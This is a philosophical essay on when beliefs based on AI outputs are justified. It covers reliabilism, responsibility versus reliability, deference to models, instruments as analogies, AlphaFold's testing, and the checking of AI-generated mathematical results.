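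A signer could be useful here. The biologist could write that her bacterium belongs to a group on which the model scored 77 percent, so that the chemist knows which figure to use. Writing only that she takes full responsibility would not give the chemist that information.

### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that an algorithm's reliability depends on how bad its errors are as well as how many it makes. An algorithm that identifies suspects from images might be right almost every time and then make one outrageous misidentification. That error would hardly change its accuracy, but Humphreys thinks it can be enough to stop us calling the algorithm reliable. Humphreys calls such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

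Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a real challenge and gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after a launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused software that had worked on every previous Ariane 4 flight, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket. The software tried to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity into a number format too small to hold it.

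Durán replies by separating different causes of a serious error. Some errors are random, such as a one-off computing fault. Durán calls these epistemic bad luck and thinks they need not change our view of the algorithm. To find out, one can run it again under similar conditions, and if the same error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. For systematic errors, Durán proposes different responses to different failures of the indicators:

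- An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. A face recognition system that has done well on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Users should then suspend their confidence until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the system, rather than writing it off.
- An indicator may be the wrong one, as when Wu and Zhang relied on accuracy alone. Anyone who learns of a better indicator that undermines the old one has to give up the old one.
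- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants the relevant community to scrutinise critical outputs like this one, and to have the last word on whether the algorithm is reliable.

These are mostly rules for changing one's mind after a serious error has come to light, so they would not have helped the owners of the first Ariane 5. Running the algorithm again is also a fairly weak test for AI. Many networks always give the same output for the same input, so a repeated error is to be expected, and nobody can relaunch a destroyed rocket. Durán instead treats the Ariane failure as a case of the wrong indicator, and concedes that the proposed conditions probably do not cover every serious error.

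Humphreys' objection combines two worries. The first is that some errors have serious consequences, which may be a good reason not to use a tool but has no obvious bearing on whether a particular output is true. The second is that an error may be so strange that it casts doubt on the tool's other outputs. If a colleague had been right about 999 enzymes and then named one that does not exist, the chemist would start to wonder how she had got the others right. A reliabilist can accept this, because a bizarre error is evidence that the tests missed some range of cases in which the tool does badly.

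### The person who uses the tool

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism measures the reliability of the wrong thing. A person, not the computer, forms the belief that matters after looking at the output, and what she concludes from it depends on what she knows.

Their example is KIARA, a project to build robots that help emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects and can mislead in places such as a contaminated laboratory.

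Suppose the map is right in 97 percent of 900 ordinary rooms and 40 percent of 100 contaminated laboratories. If a police officer believes the map every time, 913 of the officer's 1,000 beliefs will be true, or about 91 percent. An officer who has learned to ignore the map in laboratories forms only 900 beliefs, and 97 percent of them are true. Both use the same machine, but the second officer's beliefs are more reliable. Durán accepts in a footnote that the process is broader than the algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt complain that Durán draws no consequences from this.

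This seems right, but it makes the generality problem worse, because the map's reliability now depends on whether one considers police officers in general, trained officers, or this officer at the end of a night shift.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required level of reliability should depend on the moral stakes. They build on Fantl and McGrath's view that practical stakes can affect whether a person is justified. If that view is correct, a tool reliable enough for sorting holiday photos may not be reliable enough for finding radiation, even with the same error rate. Schmidt and Blatt add that false alarms and missed dangers may need separate limits, and that errors may be distributed unfairly between social groups. A reliabilist who rejects the view about stakes could still require more accuracy before anybody acts on the map.

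Most people cannot make such an assessment themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify these systems. Certifiers would test the machine together with its users and need a "construction model" from the developer, which lists the system's main components, design choices and expected problems. A certificate is a kind of signature, but its credibility comes from the testing.

### Measuring people and AI together

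Ferrario and colleagues take a similar step for predictions that a person makes with an AI system's help. The process they consider is the person and the system working together under a fixed procedure. Their account matters for the chemist because it covers third parties, who they say are justified in believing the joint result when that process is reliable.

One indicator of this is *complementarity*, which means that the two do better together than either does alone. If L is the rate of error, complementarity holds when

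L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)).

A person and an AI system show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Suppose doctors are wrong on 12 percent of cases and an AI system on 10 percent. Doctors who are wrong on 7 percent when using the system show complementarity, but doctors who are wrong on 11 percent do not, although they have improved. Ferrario and colleagues treat a record of complementarity as strong evidence that the joint process is reliable, but not as what makes it reliable. Complementarity is not sufficient for reliability, because a team that is wrong half the time would show it if the person alone and the AI alone were both worse. It is not necessary either, because nobody can improve on a perfect AI system. An overall gain can also hide losses for particular groups, which is the generality problem again.

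They also want to know how much extra time the gain takes. In the example, the team makes 3 fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI system alone. If this takes the doctors an extra 6 minutes per case, the gain is half a percentage point per minute. This would be worthwhile for a hospital that requires at least 0.4 points per minute, but not for one that requires 0.6.

The evidence for complementarity is not encouraging. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies. People using AI often did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two in prediction tasks and better in creative tasks, such as producing text or images. The biologist's question about the enzyme looks more like prediction. So involving a person, even one who has the final say, does not guarantee a more reliable result than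 the AI system would give alone. If the model were right 95 percent of the time alone and 93 percent of the time after the biologist's review, the chemist would have slightly better grounds for believing the unreviewed answer.

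## Believing responsibly and believing reliably

A biologist who believes whatever the model answers, and never asks how often it is right, seems to be doing something wrong even if the model is very reliable. Her apparent fault is a lack of what philosophers call *epistemic responsibility*, which includes looking for evidence, listening to objections and believing no more than the evidence supports. Accountability is largely a way of holding people to such conduct, so a signature would matter much more if believing responsibly were enough to justify a belief.

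### Norman and the demon's victim

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant called Norman, whose power is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York City. The belief is true, but he has no other basis for it. Process reliabilism seems to count Norman as justified. BonJour thinks he is not, because from Norman's own point of view he is right only by luck.

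Stewart Cohen came up with the opposite case and first published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* presents it through two women. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, in another possible world, has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her. (Descartes used a demon instead of a computer, which gave the problem its name.) Vicki reasons as carefully as Norma and cannot detect the deception, but almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, most epistemologists who have discussed the case think Vicki is as justified as Norma. If they are right, a belief can be justified even though it comes from an unreliable process.

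The biologist could be in any of four positions:

| | The process is reliable | The process is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| She believes responsibly | Like Norma. She reads a test in which the model got 190 of 200 related bacteria right, and it really is that good. | Like Vicki. She reads the same report, but the testers invented the figures and the model is right half the time. |
| She does not believe responsibly | Like Norman. She never asks whether anyone has tested the model, but it is right 95 percent of the time. | She ignores a warning that the model does badly on this family of bacteria, and the warning is correct. |

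The biologist could sign the same statement of responsibility whether or not she formed her belief responsibly, and whether or not she formed it reliably. The chemist deciding whether to spend a year on the enzyme mostly needs to know whether she formed it reliably. A committee investigating the biologist's conduct afterwards would care more about whether she formed it responsibly.

Reliabilists disagree about whether Vicki is justified. Some say she is not, though Graham notes that they usually grant that she is rational. In 1988 Goldman distinguished *strong* justification, which requires a reliable process, from *weak* justification, which a belief has when the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. On this view Vicki is weakly justified, and so is the biologist with the invented test report.

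BonJour objected that Vicki seems to be at least as justified as Norma, which a second-best kind of justification doesn't capture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Robert Audi's point that someone who has been brainwashed may also be blameless, but Vicki's beliefs have more in their favor because her experience supports them. Similarly, the biologist with the invented report has some support for her belief, even if it is misleading. A biologist who signs conscientiously because no test exists has no such support, so Vicki's case doesn't help her.

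### Can responsibility replace reliability?

Here is an argument that it can:

1. A belief is justified if the believer has met her duties as a believer.
2. A signer who accepts accountability for an AI output, and does all that anyone can ask of her, has met those duties.
3. So she is justified in believing the output.

The first premise has a long history. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, finds it in most attempts to explain what justification is. The premise treats beliefs like conduct. A traveller's spending on taxis is justified if it broke no rule, and on this view a belief is justified if holding it breaks no intellectual obligation. The second premise is appealing because the model is opaque. If no human can follow how the model reached its answer, it seems unfair to demand that the biologist do so. Perhaps all anyone can ask is that she check that the answer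 is plausible, read the literature and be ready to defend what she publishes.

W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) is the classic statement of the view that we have duties about what we believe, but its main example raises a problem for the second premise. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants across the ocean, though people have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. He talks himself out of his doubts because the ship has survived many voyages and Providence will protect the passengers, and he sincerely comes to believe that it is safe. The ship sinks. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

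Accepting full responsibility for the passengers' lives in writing would not have helped the shipowner, because his duty was to have the ship inspected before he made up his mind. The same is true of the biologist, so the argument depends on what "all that anyone can ask" includes.

Believing responsibly plausibly includes looking for evidence of reliability. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that people who have no basis of their own for evaluating a claim have a duty to evaluate its source's reliability. The biologist can't follow the model's computation, but she can ask whether anyone has compared its answers with laboratory results, or compare a few herself. If the answers match well, her belief is justified by that evidence rather than by her signature.

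Suppose instead that she looks everywhere, finds no tests and can't run any. She has done her best, and the argument says she may believe the answer. But she could have suspended judgement. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, give the example of whether the number of ducks is even. Nobody can find out, and that doesn't entitle anyone to pick an answer. If the biologist's duties require her to suspend judgement when she has too little evidence, she breaks them by believing. If they don't, she can meet all of them and still have no good reason to think that the bacterium needs the enzyme.

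Alston rejects the first premise because we can't choose most of our beliefs. Someone who sees a car coming down the street can't decide to believe that the street is empty. The duties must therefore concern things that affect our beliefs indirectly, such as getting a second opinion, checking whether we have considered all the evidence, or training ourselves to be more critical of gossip. Alston holds that, on the best version of the duty-based view, a belief is justified unless it results from neglecting such duties.

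But people can fulfil all these duties and still believe things for very bad reasons. Alston imagines someone who grew up in an isolated community where everybody accepts the traditions of the tribe, and who has never met anything that casts doubt on them. Another example is a student who cannot follow abstract philosophy and comes away from Locke's *Essay* thinking that Locke held everything to be a matter of opinion. Neither could reasonably have done better, but tradition may be a very poor guide to distant events, and the student has bad reasons for a false belief about Locke. A young biologist could be in a similar position if she trained in a laboratory where everybody treated the model's answers as settled. Alston concludes that justification requires adequate grounds, meaning grounds that strongly indicate that the belief is true.

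Peels (2017), in *Responsible belief and epistemic justification*, still defends the duty-based view of justification, arguing that it is concerned with truth and resembles how we justify actions. Peels thinks that justification of this kind may well be necessary for knowledge. If Peels is right, the first premise may hold, but the biologist still has a duty to look for evidence or else suspend judgement.

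### Credit for the person, justification for the belief

Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man who believes, without evidence, that someone is spying on him. An uncontrollable desire for attention makes him believe it. He doesn't deserve blame, since he can't help it, but his belief is unjustified. Someone who sees that the lights are on can't help believing it either and deserves no praise, but that belief is justified. We praise or blame people for what they control, whereas on Feldman and Conee's view a belief is justified if it fits the evidence. They see nothing wrong with a standard that people sometimes can't meet. Most students can't get an A in some courses, but that doesn't mean the teacher should give them one for trying.

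Alston makes a similar point about duties with the example of a host. If a host has a duty to make a guest feel welcome, one can ask whether the guest felt welcome, whether the host believed the arrangements would work, whether the available facts supported that belief, and whether the host made the arrangements for that reason. A host who did everything the facts supported deserves no blame, even if the guest had a miserable evening. Similarly, the chemist who relies on a careful biologist's false claim ends up with a false belief, even though the biologist is blameless.

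Accepting accountability can earn the biologist credit. It is honest of her to say who will answer for the claim, and it takes some courage if the claim might be wrong. Praise and blame fit signing better than believing, because she can choose whether to sign. But if she signed without checking anything, as the shipowner might have done, she deserves blame for encouraging others to rely on her. Even when she deserves credit, the chemist can admire her for signing and still reasonably doubt the claim.

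### Views that require both

Many philosophers want to keep both responsibility and reliability. Wayne Riggs argued that forming beliefs responsibly can conflict with forming them in a way that makes them likely to be true, and he recommended two independent concepts of justification, according to Katzav's critical discussion, *Riggs on Strong Justification* (1998). Others try to combine responsibility and reliability in one account.

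Hilary Kornblith closely linked believing responsibly and believing reliably in 1983. Kornblith held that whether a belief is justified depends on how responsibly the believer inquired. But a responsible inquirer wants true beliefs, and so wants to form beliefs in ways that lead to the truth. In Kornblith's example, a young physicist called Jones presents a paper defending a theory. A senior colleague makes a devastating objection, but Jones, who can't tolerate criticism, doesn't hear it. Kornblith thinks Jones is no longer justified in believing the theory. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* agrees, on the ground that the colleague's testimony defeats the justification whether or not Jones hears it.

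Feldman and Conee disagree. If Jones notices a colleague objecting, that is already evidence against the theory. If Jones is too lost in self-admiration to notice, the evidence hasn't changed, so the belief is as justified as before, despite Jones's bad character. The biologist would be like Jones if she left the developer's error notices unopened. Whether or not her belief was justified, the notices would still bear on whether the bacterium needs the enzyme, so the chemist would want to know about them. On Feldman and Conee's view, a justified belief may be of little use to somebody else, because it only has to fit the believer's own evidence.

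Williams (2008) argues in *Responsibility and Reliability* that human knowledge needs both responsibility and reliability, and that philosophers have had trouble combining them because they ask too much of a responsible believer. In *What's So Special About Human Knowledge?* (2015), Williams describes knowledge as a kind of authority that requires both a degree of reliability that suits the context and responsibility, which covers accountability, due diligence and liability to sanction.

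Williams borrows the useful idea of *strict* liability from law. Someone who turns out to be unreliable loses her authority even if it wasn't her fault. The biologist with the invented test report has been diligent and is ready to answer for her claim, and nobody should reproach her. But once the report is found to be invented, the chemist should stop relying on what the biologist published with the model's help, at least until someone tests it properly. Accepting accountability doesn't protect the biologist from this, and is more like agreeing to the terms on which she can lose her standing.

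On Williams's account, people are entitled to their beliefs by default, as long as they can recognise an appropriate question and respond to it. They don't have to monitor themselves constantly. But if the chemist asks whether anybody has tested the model on this family of bacteria, the biologist has to say something about tests.

*Human Knowledge/Human Knowers* (2015), a commentary on Williams, agrees that when we say an adult knows something, we usually credit her with this sort of authority. But this may be a fact about adult humans as knowers rather than about a special kind of knowledge. If so, the biologist could know that the bacterium needs the enzyme without being able to answer for it, though the chemist would still have a reason to want someone who can.

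In *To the Best of Our Knowledge* (2018), Sanford Goldberg argues that the standards for belief come from what others are entitled to expect of us. Everyone can expect us to form beliefs reliably and to keep them consistent with our other beliefs. Professions create further expectations. Patients can expect a doctor to keep up with important research, so if a major study has shown that a treatment doesn't work, a doctor who never read it should have known. On Goldberg's view, evidence we should have had can undermine a belief much as evidence we do have can. Goldberg used to deny that demon victims like Vicki have justified beliefs but, Graham reports, has changed his mind.

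On this account, signing for an AI output makes justification harder to get. Suppose biologists who sign for AI outputs normally check them against published test results, and their colleagues rely on this. A signer who skips the check fails to do what others are entitled to expect, and test results she never looked at can count against her belief. Someone who mentions the same answer over lunch as something the model came up with creates no such expectation.

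### How far to defer to a model

If responsible believers must care about reliability, they will sometimes have to set their own judgement aside, which can feel irresponsible. *In praise of epistemic irresponsibility* (Bishop, 2000) reviews evidence that, on many real-world problems, the most reliable practical strategies go against the virtues that philosophers associate with responsible belief, such as having good reasons and fitting the evidence. So either responsibility does not require those virtues, or responsible people are not generally more reliable.

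*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) compares two ways to defer to AI. Under *preemptionism*, the output of an AI system that is more reliable than the user replaces her own reasons. Under the *total evidence* view, which Lange prefers, the user weighs the output together with her own reasons.

Suppose the biologist and the model both answer yes-or-no questions about whether a bacterium needs a particular enzyme. The model is right on 95 of 100 questions and the biologist on 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68 questions and disagree on 32. If she took her own side in half of the disagreements, she would be right on only about 82 or 83. Preemptionists use this sort of calculation to argue against deferring only some of the time.

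But it only shows that she shouldn't give her own judgement too much weight. When the two agree, their shared answer is right about 98 percent of the time, and when they disagree, the model is right about 89 percent of the time. If she weighs everything properly, she will side with the model every time, just as a preemptionist would, and be right on the same 95 questions. But she does gain a better idea of where the mistakes are. On average, 3.5 of the model's 5 errors are among the 32 disputed answers. If she has time to test 32 answers, she should test those, since 32 chosen at random would contain only 1.6 errors on average.

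Her own evidence can also be strong enough to overturn the model's answer. If a laboratory test that is right 99 percent of the time contradicts the model's answer, that answer is about 16 percent likely to be right. All of this assumes her reasons are independent of the model's. If she learned her view from papers in the model's training data, counting it separately may count the same evidence twice.

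Lange's rule is to defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but to withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the range of cases on which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

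The default does not apply to the biologist's model, because nobody has tested it and it has no established advantage. She can treat its answer as a suggestion worth testing. Lange thinks few systems meet the requirements, though medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close.

Opacity makes the rule hard to follow. A user can't easily tell whether a neural network has already taken a reason into account, and the network may give no sign that a question is outside its range. Lange admits that the view is demanding and wants systems that help users notice such problems. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, go further and make such help a condition of warranted reliance. Besides being accurate, a system has to make its limits clear, let people inspect and contest its outputs, and give proper weight to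 their knowledge and experience. They point out that one user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, while another accepts the same output because the interface makes it look authoritative. A study that only counted how often users accept correct answers would score both users the same.

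## Instruments: testing the tool and checking each output

People rarely examine the evidence for a thermometer's reading, and nobody thinks them careless. The biologist relies on her incubator's thermometer this way every day. If she can be justified in relying on an instrument like this, perhaps she can be justified in relying on her AI model too.

Somebody has *calibrated* the thermometer by comparing its readings with an independent standard. Suppose a technician put it in a water bath beside a more accurate thermometer, and it read 0.4 degrees too high at every temperature from 20 to 50 degrees. The biologist can then subtract 0.4 from each reading. The more accurate thermometer was itself calibrated, and the chain of comparisons ends at fixed points such as 0.01 °C, the only temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can coexist.

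There is also a theory of how the thermometer works. Mercury expands by nearly the same amount for every degree it warms, so a thermometer that is right at 36 and 38 degrees will be right at 37, even if nobody tested it there. The theory also gives a limit to the thermometer's use, since mercury freezes at about −39 °C. The manufacturer may have calibrated only a sample of its thermometers, so the biologist trusts that it made hers with the same care as the ones it tested.

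People have often relied on instruments without a theory to explain them, as Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. For a long time, scientists used mercury thermometers only because the expansion of mercury matched temperature so closely. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly explain how lenses bend light, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH.

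### The people behind an instrument

Goldberg (2017) argues in *Epistemically engineered environments* that someone who relies on an instrument also depends on other people. The social practices of making and using clocks and thermometers have norms that require these instruments to be reliable and easy to interpret, and users are entitled to expect designers and manufacturers to follow those norms. Anyone who knows how such practices usually work can infer, without seeing a calibration record, that a particular instrument probably meets the norms.

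Her justification then depends partly on whether other people did their job. In Bertrand Russell's example, a man glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually say he is justified in his belief but does not know the time. Goldberg thinks whether he is justified depends on the practice of maintaining clocks. If people are entitled to expect somebody to wind and check the clocks, the man can lose his justification because nobody did.

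Users are also entitled to expect to be told about any change that affects how they use an instrument. Suppose the developer replaced the biologist's model with a version that was worse on bacteria and didn't tell her. On Goldberg's account, she might no longer be justified in believing its answers, though she had done nothing wrong. But it is unclear how much she is entitled to expect of the developer. A company that sells faulty thermometers breaks a widely recognised norm. There is no comparable norm for how well a general-purpose AI model must answer questions about an obscure enzyme, so she can infer much less from the fact that the model is on sale.

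In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg distinguishes relying on an instrument from relying on a speaker. When someone believes what another person says, the process behind the belief extends into the speaker, but Goldberg denies that it extends into a clock when someone reads the time. Freiman and Miller (2020) note in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that the standard view in epistemology is that only humans can testify, which would group the model with the clock.

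### Why a neural network is an odd instrument

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks, but holds that this justification is of a different kind from the one for relying on instruments.

Some instruments are *physically mediated*, meaning a physical process connects their readings to the world. A Geiger counter contains gas in a strong electric field. A radioactive particle knocks an electron loose from the gas, that electron knocks others loose, and the resulting avalanche produces a charge the device can detect. As long as the voltage is high enough, this has to happen. The user does not need to know why, provided she has good reason to think the radiation causes the reading.

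Other instruments are *theoretically mediated*, meaning they carry out a procedure based on known principles. For example, a simulation of a double pendulum solves the equations of motion with approximation methods that mathematicians understand. Nobody can follow every step of a long simulation, but people know what each step is for and could do the calculation by hand if they had the time.

A neural network has no physical link to the thing it makes predictions about. Its output depends only on the input and the weights, so in principle one could calculate it by hand. In these respects it resembles a theoretically mediated instrument, such as a simulation. But the developers of a simulation choose its principles, whereas a network gets its weights from training, and nobody can say which general rules the weights embody, if any, or when those rules apply.

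Duede thinks that test results alone, which provide a "brute inductive" justification, are not enough reason to rely on a network. Developers usually test a network on data from the same source as the training data, and several networks can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in use. Many real-world quantities also take extreme values far more often than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test can miss the kinds of cases that users will meet. If people could see how a network worked, they could discard the versions that had learned the wrong thing.

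This argument may seem to count against thermometers too, because people trusted them on their record before they had a theory of how they worked. But the thermometer's record is a better guide to new cases. Mercury that has expanded evenly a thousand times will do so again, since it is the same substance under the same laws. There is no similar reason to expect a network that was right about 190 of 200 bacteria to be right about the next one, which may differ from the others in a way that matters. Still, this looks like a difference of degree, since good results on many deliberately varied tests would give users fairly good grounds for relying on a network.

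Duede also considers techniques for studying a network from outside, such as changing an input slightly and seeing how the output changes. These techniques are not yet robust, and they give more information about particular outputs than about the network as a whole. But Duede thinks they are a promising new way to justify reliance, and that they need their own philosophy of science.

### The expert as a black box

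*AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) compares opaque AI with human experts. People leave their homes because meteorologists predict a hurricane, and patients accept diagnoses that they could not fully understand without training as doctors. The expert's reasoning is a black box to a layperson, but deferring to it is still reasonable and ethically responsible. Ross argues that people could relate to some opaque AI systems in a similar way. He holds that people demand transparency mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness, so if they can establish trustworthiness in some other way, they may be permitted to use an opaque system even when a lot is at stake. Refusing to use one also has drawbacks, because the speed and complexity that make AI opaque often make it useful in areas such as health and agriculture.

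Duede agrees that science requires researchers to take one another's word, but does not think this justifies relying on AI outputs. Suppose a physicist believes a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. The mathematician's reputation and the review are reasons to think that good reasons for the theorem exist, but those good reasons are in the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end "with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them, so the chain never reaches such a person.

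The two arguments partly address different questions. Ross asks when it is ethical to use an opaque system, and Duede asks what justifies believing its outputs. On belief, Duede seems right about the mathematician. If no colleague could follow her proofs, her reputation would be a much weaker reason to believe her. But anyone can count how often it rained when a forecaster said it would, so a forecaster with 20 years of accurate forecasts deserves belief even if no colleague can reconstruct her reasoning. Ross's comparison therefore works best for experts whose predictions people can soon check against what happened.

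### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is probably the best example of an opaque network that people were justified in relying on because of testing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment is slow and expensive. Laboratories had deposited about 170,000 structures in the main public archive by 2020, according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, far fewer than the number of known amino acid sequences.

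Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a regular contest in protein structure prediction. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. They give each team only the amino acid sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

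The contest is a much better test than a developer's own figures, because no team could tune its system to answers that only the laboratories had. But it includes only proteins whose shapes laboratories have managed to determine, and AlphaFold may do worse on others.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the structure around it will match an experiment. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and a score below 50 often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. If the chemist wants to design a drug that fits into a pocket on the enzyme, she can use a prediction in which the pocket scores 95 and a loop on the far side scores 40. She can't rely on it if the scores are reversed, even if the average for the whole protein is good. The score is useful only because Jumper's team checked it against real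 structures and found that it tracked the actual accuracy. Most AI tools offer no comparable score. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser 2026) quotes an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao complains that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately".

AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when researchers know only a few related sequences, because it works partly by comparing them. It usually predicts a single shape, although many proteins switch between several. It also leaves out the small molecules that bind to proteins and can change their shape. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with the raw maps that crystallographers use to determine structures. Many matched closely, but some differed from the maps even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating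 the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, over a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined by 2020. Scientists usually use predictions from its database without testing them. In one drug discovery project, researchers used a predicted structure to generate candidate molecules, then tested a selection of them in the laboratory. They weren't trying to confirm the structure, but if a molecule binds to the pocket it was designed for, that is some evidence that the predicted pocket was right.

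### Are untested predictions knowledge?

Ortmann uses AlphaFold against Koskinen to argue that established reliability is enough. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* raises a narrower question, which is whether the structures that nobody has tested count as scientific knowledge. It sets out three claims that all seem plausible but conflict:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if people can derive it in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
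3. Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human has it or has any way of getting it.

If AlphaFold's untested predictions are knowledge, as claim 1 allows, then by claim 2 they must derive from some principle that is also scientific knowledge. Nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold, so the only candidate is whatever AlphaFold learned in training. But no human can access that, which contradicts claim 3.

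*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* keeps claims 1 and 2. In favour of claim 1, it argues that scientists have treated predictions as knowledge before. Astronomers worked out in 1846 that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and some people would say that they had discovered Neptune before anybody saw it. In favour of claim 2, it argues that astronomers know Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit, whereas a person with one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know that she will lose. Similarly, a guru with an unexplained talent for predicting Nobel Prize discoveries wouldn't have scientific knowledge of them.

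So it rejects claim 3, relying on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and that no individual has to have it. For Bird, something can count as knowledge if it has the form of a claim that could be true or false, there are ways to filter out falsehoods, and people can use it in further work. AlphaFold's predictions meet these conditions, and supposedly so does the principle behind them.

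This solution requires AlphaFold to have learned something like a real principle of protein folding. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* assumes this for the sake of argument, but admits that the network may use shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. It would be simpler to loosen claim 2, so that a prediction can also be knowledge if it comes from enough data and a good method of filtering out errors. The paper objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable. A reliabilist would answer that reliability is what makes the prediction knowledge.

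The comparison with a lottery is also doubtful. Every ticket has the same chance, and the holder has no evidence about hers in particular. AlphaFold's confidence scores vary between proteins and within them, so the chemist whose pocket scores 95 has evidence about her own case. That evidence is statistical and may not be enough for knowledge, but whether to spend a year on the drug depends on how likely the structure is to be right.

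### Checking the output instead

CASP14 tested a tool, AlphaFold, by measuring its accuracy over a range of proteins. Users then have to infer that it will be similarly accurate on theirs. Checking an output means finding out whether that particular output is right, and if the check is good enough, it doesn't matter how reliable the tool is.

In mathematics, a cap set is a collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s, all the same length, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For lists of eight numbers, the largest known cap set had 496 lists until researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that generate cap sets and found one with 512. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, note that nobody can follow how the model produced the program, but a mathematician can easily check the result. For any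 two lists, exactly one third list would complete a forbidden trio, so a laptop can check the cap set almost instantly by going through its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third list is never in the collection.

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep learning opacity in scientific discovery* that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests what to look at and scientists then justify the result independently. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which somebody comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is true. Here the network contributes only to discovery, so how it arrived at the suggestion is irrelevant to the justification. For example, a network found that certain algebraic and geometric properties of knots were related. Mathematicians worked out why, formulated a theorem and proved it, and the proof doesn't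 mention the network. Opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat an output as a claim about the world and have nothing else to support it.

In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi turns this distinction into a rule that scientists should use AI systems for discovery and not for justification, because most AI systems in science are black boxes. The biologist could ask her model for ideas about enzymes but would have to test the one she published. Taken literally, the rule would also stop scientists from treating AlphaFold's untested structures as established facts, which many do. That seems too strict for a tool with AlphaFold's record, though about right for the biologist's untested model.

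The tool's reliability still matters if the check can make mistakes. Suppose a check accepts 99 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones. If 80 of every 100 claims from a model are true, the check accepts about 79 true claims and 0.2 false ones, so more than 99 percent of the accepted claims are true. If only 5 in 100 are true, it accepts about 5 true claims and 1 false one, and the share falls to about 84 percent. Someone who uses a model to generate thousands of unlikely claims therefore needs a much stricter check than someone who uses it for routine questions.

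### Proofs without an accountable author

Mathematics has the strictest checks, and several AI-generated proofs appeared there in November and December 2026. The proofs differ in how much people contributed to them.

On November 23, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, researchers had looked for a way to find it in time proportional to the size of the network without using random choices. According to their account, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted that month in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and the human authors verified, simplified and clarified them.

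These authors are accountable in the ordinary way, and they understand the proof. If a reader finds a gap, they can say how to fill it or admit that they can't. Nobody has to rely on their willingness to do so, because other specialists can follow the argument on the page. Their checking improved the paper, and the simplification made it easier for others to check.

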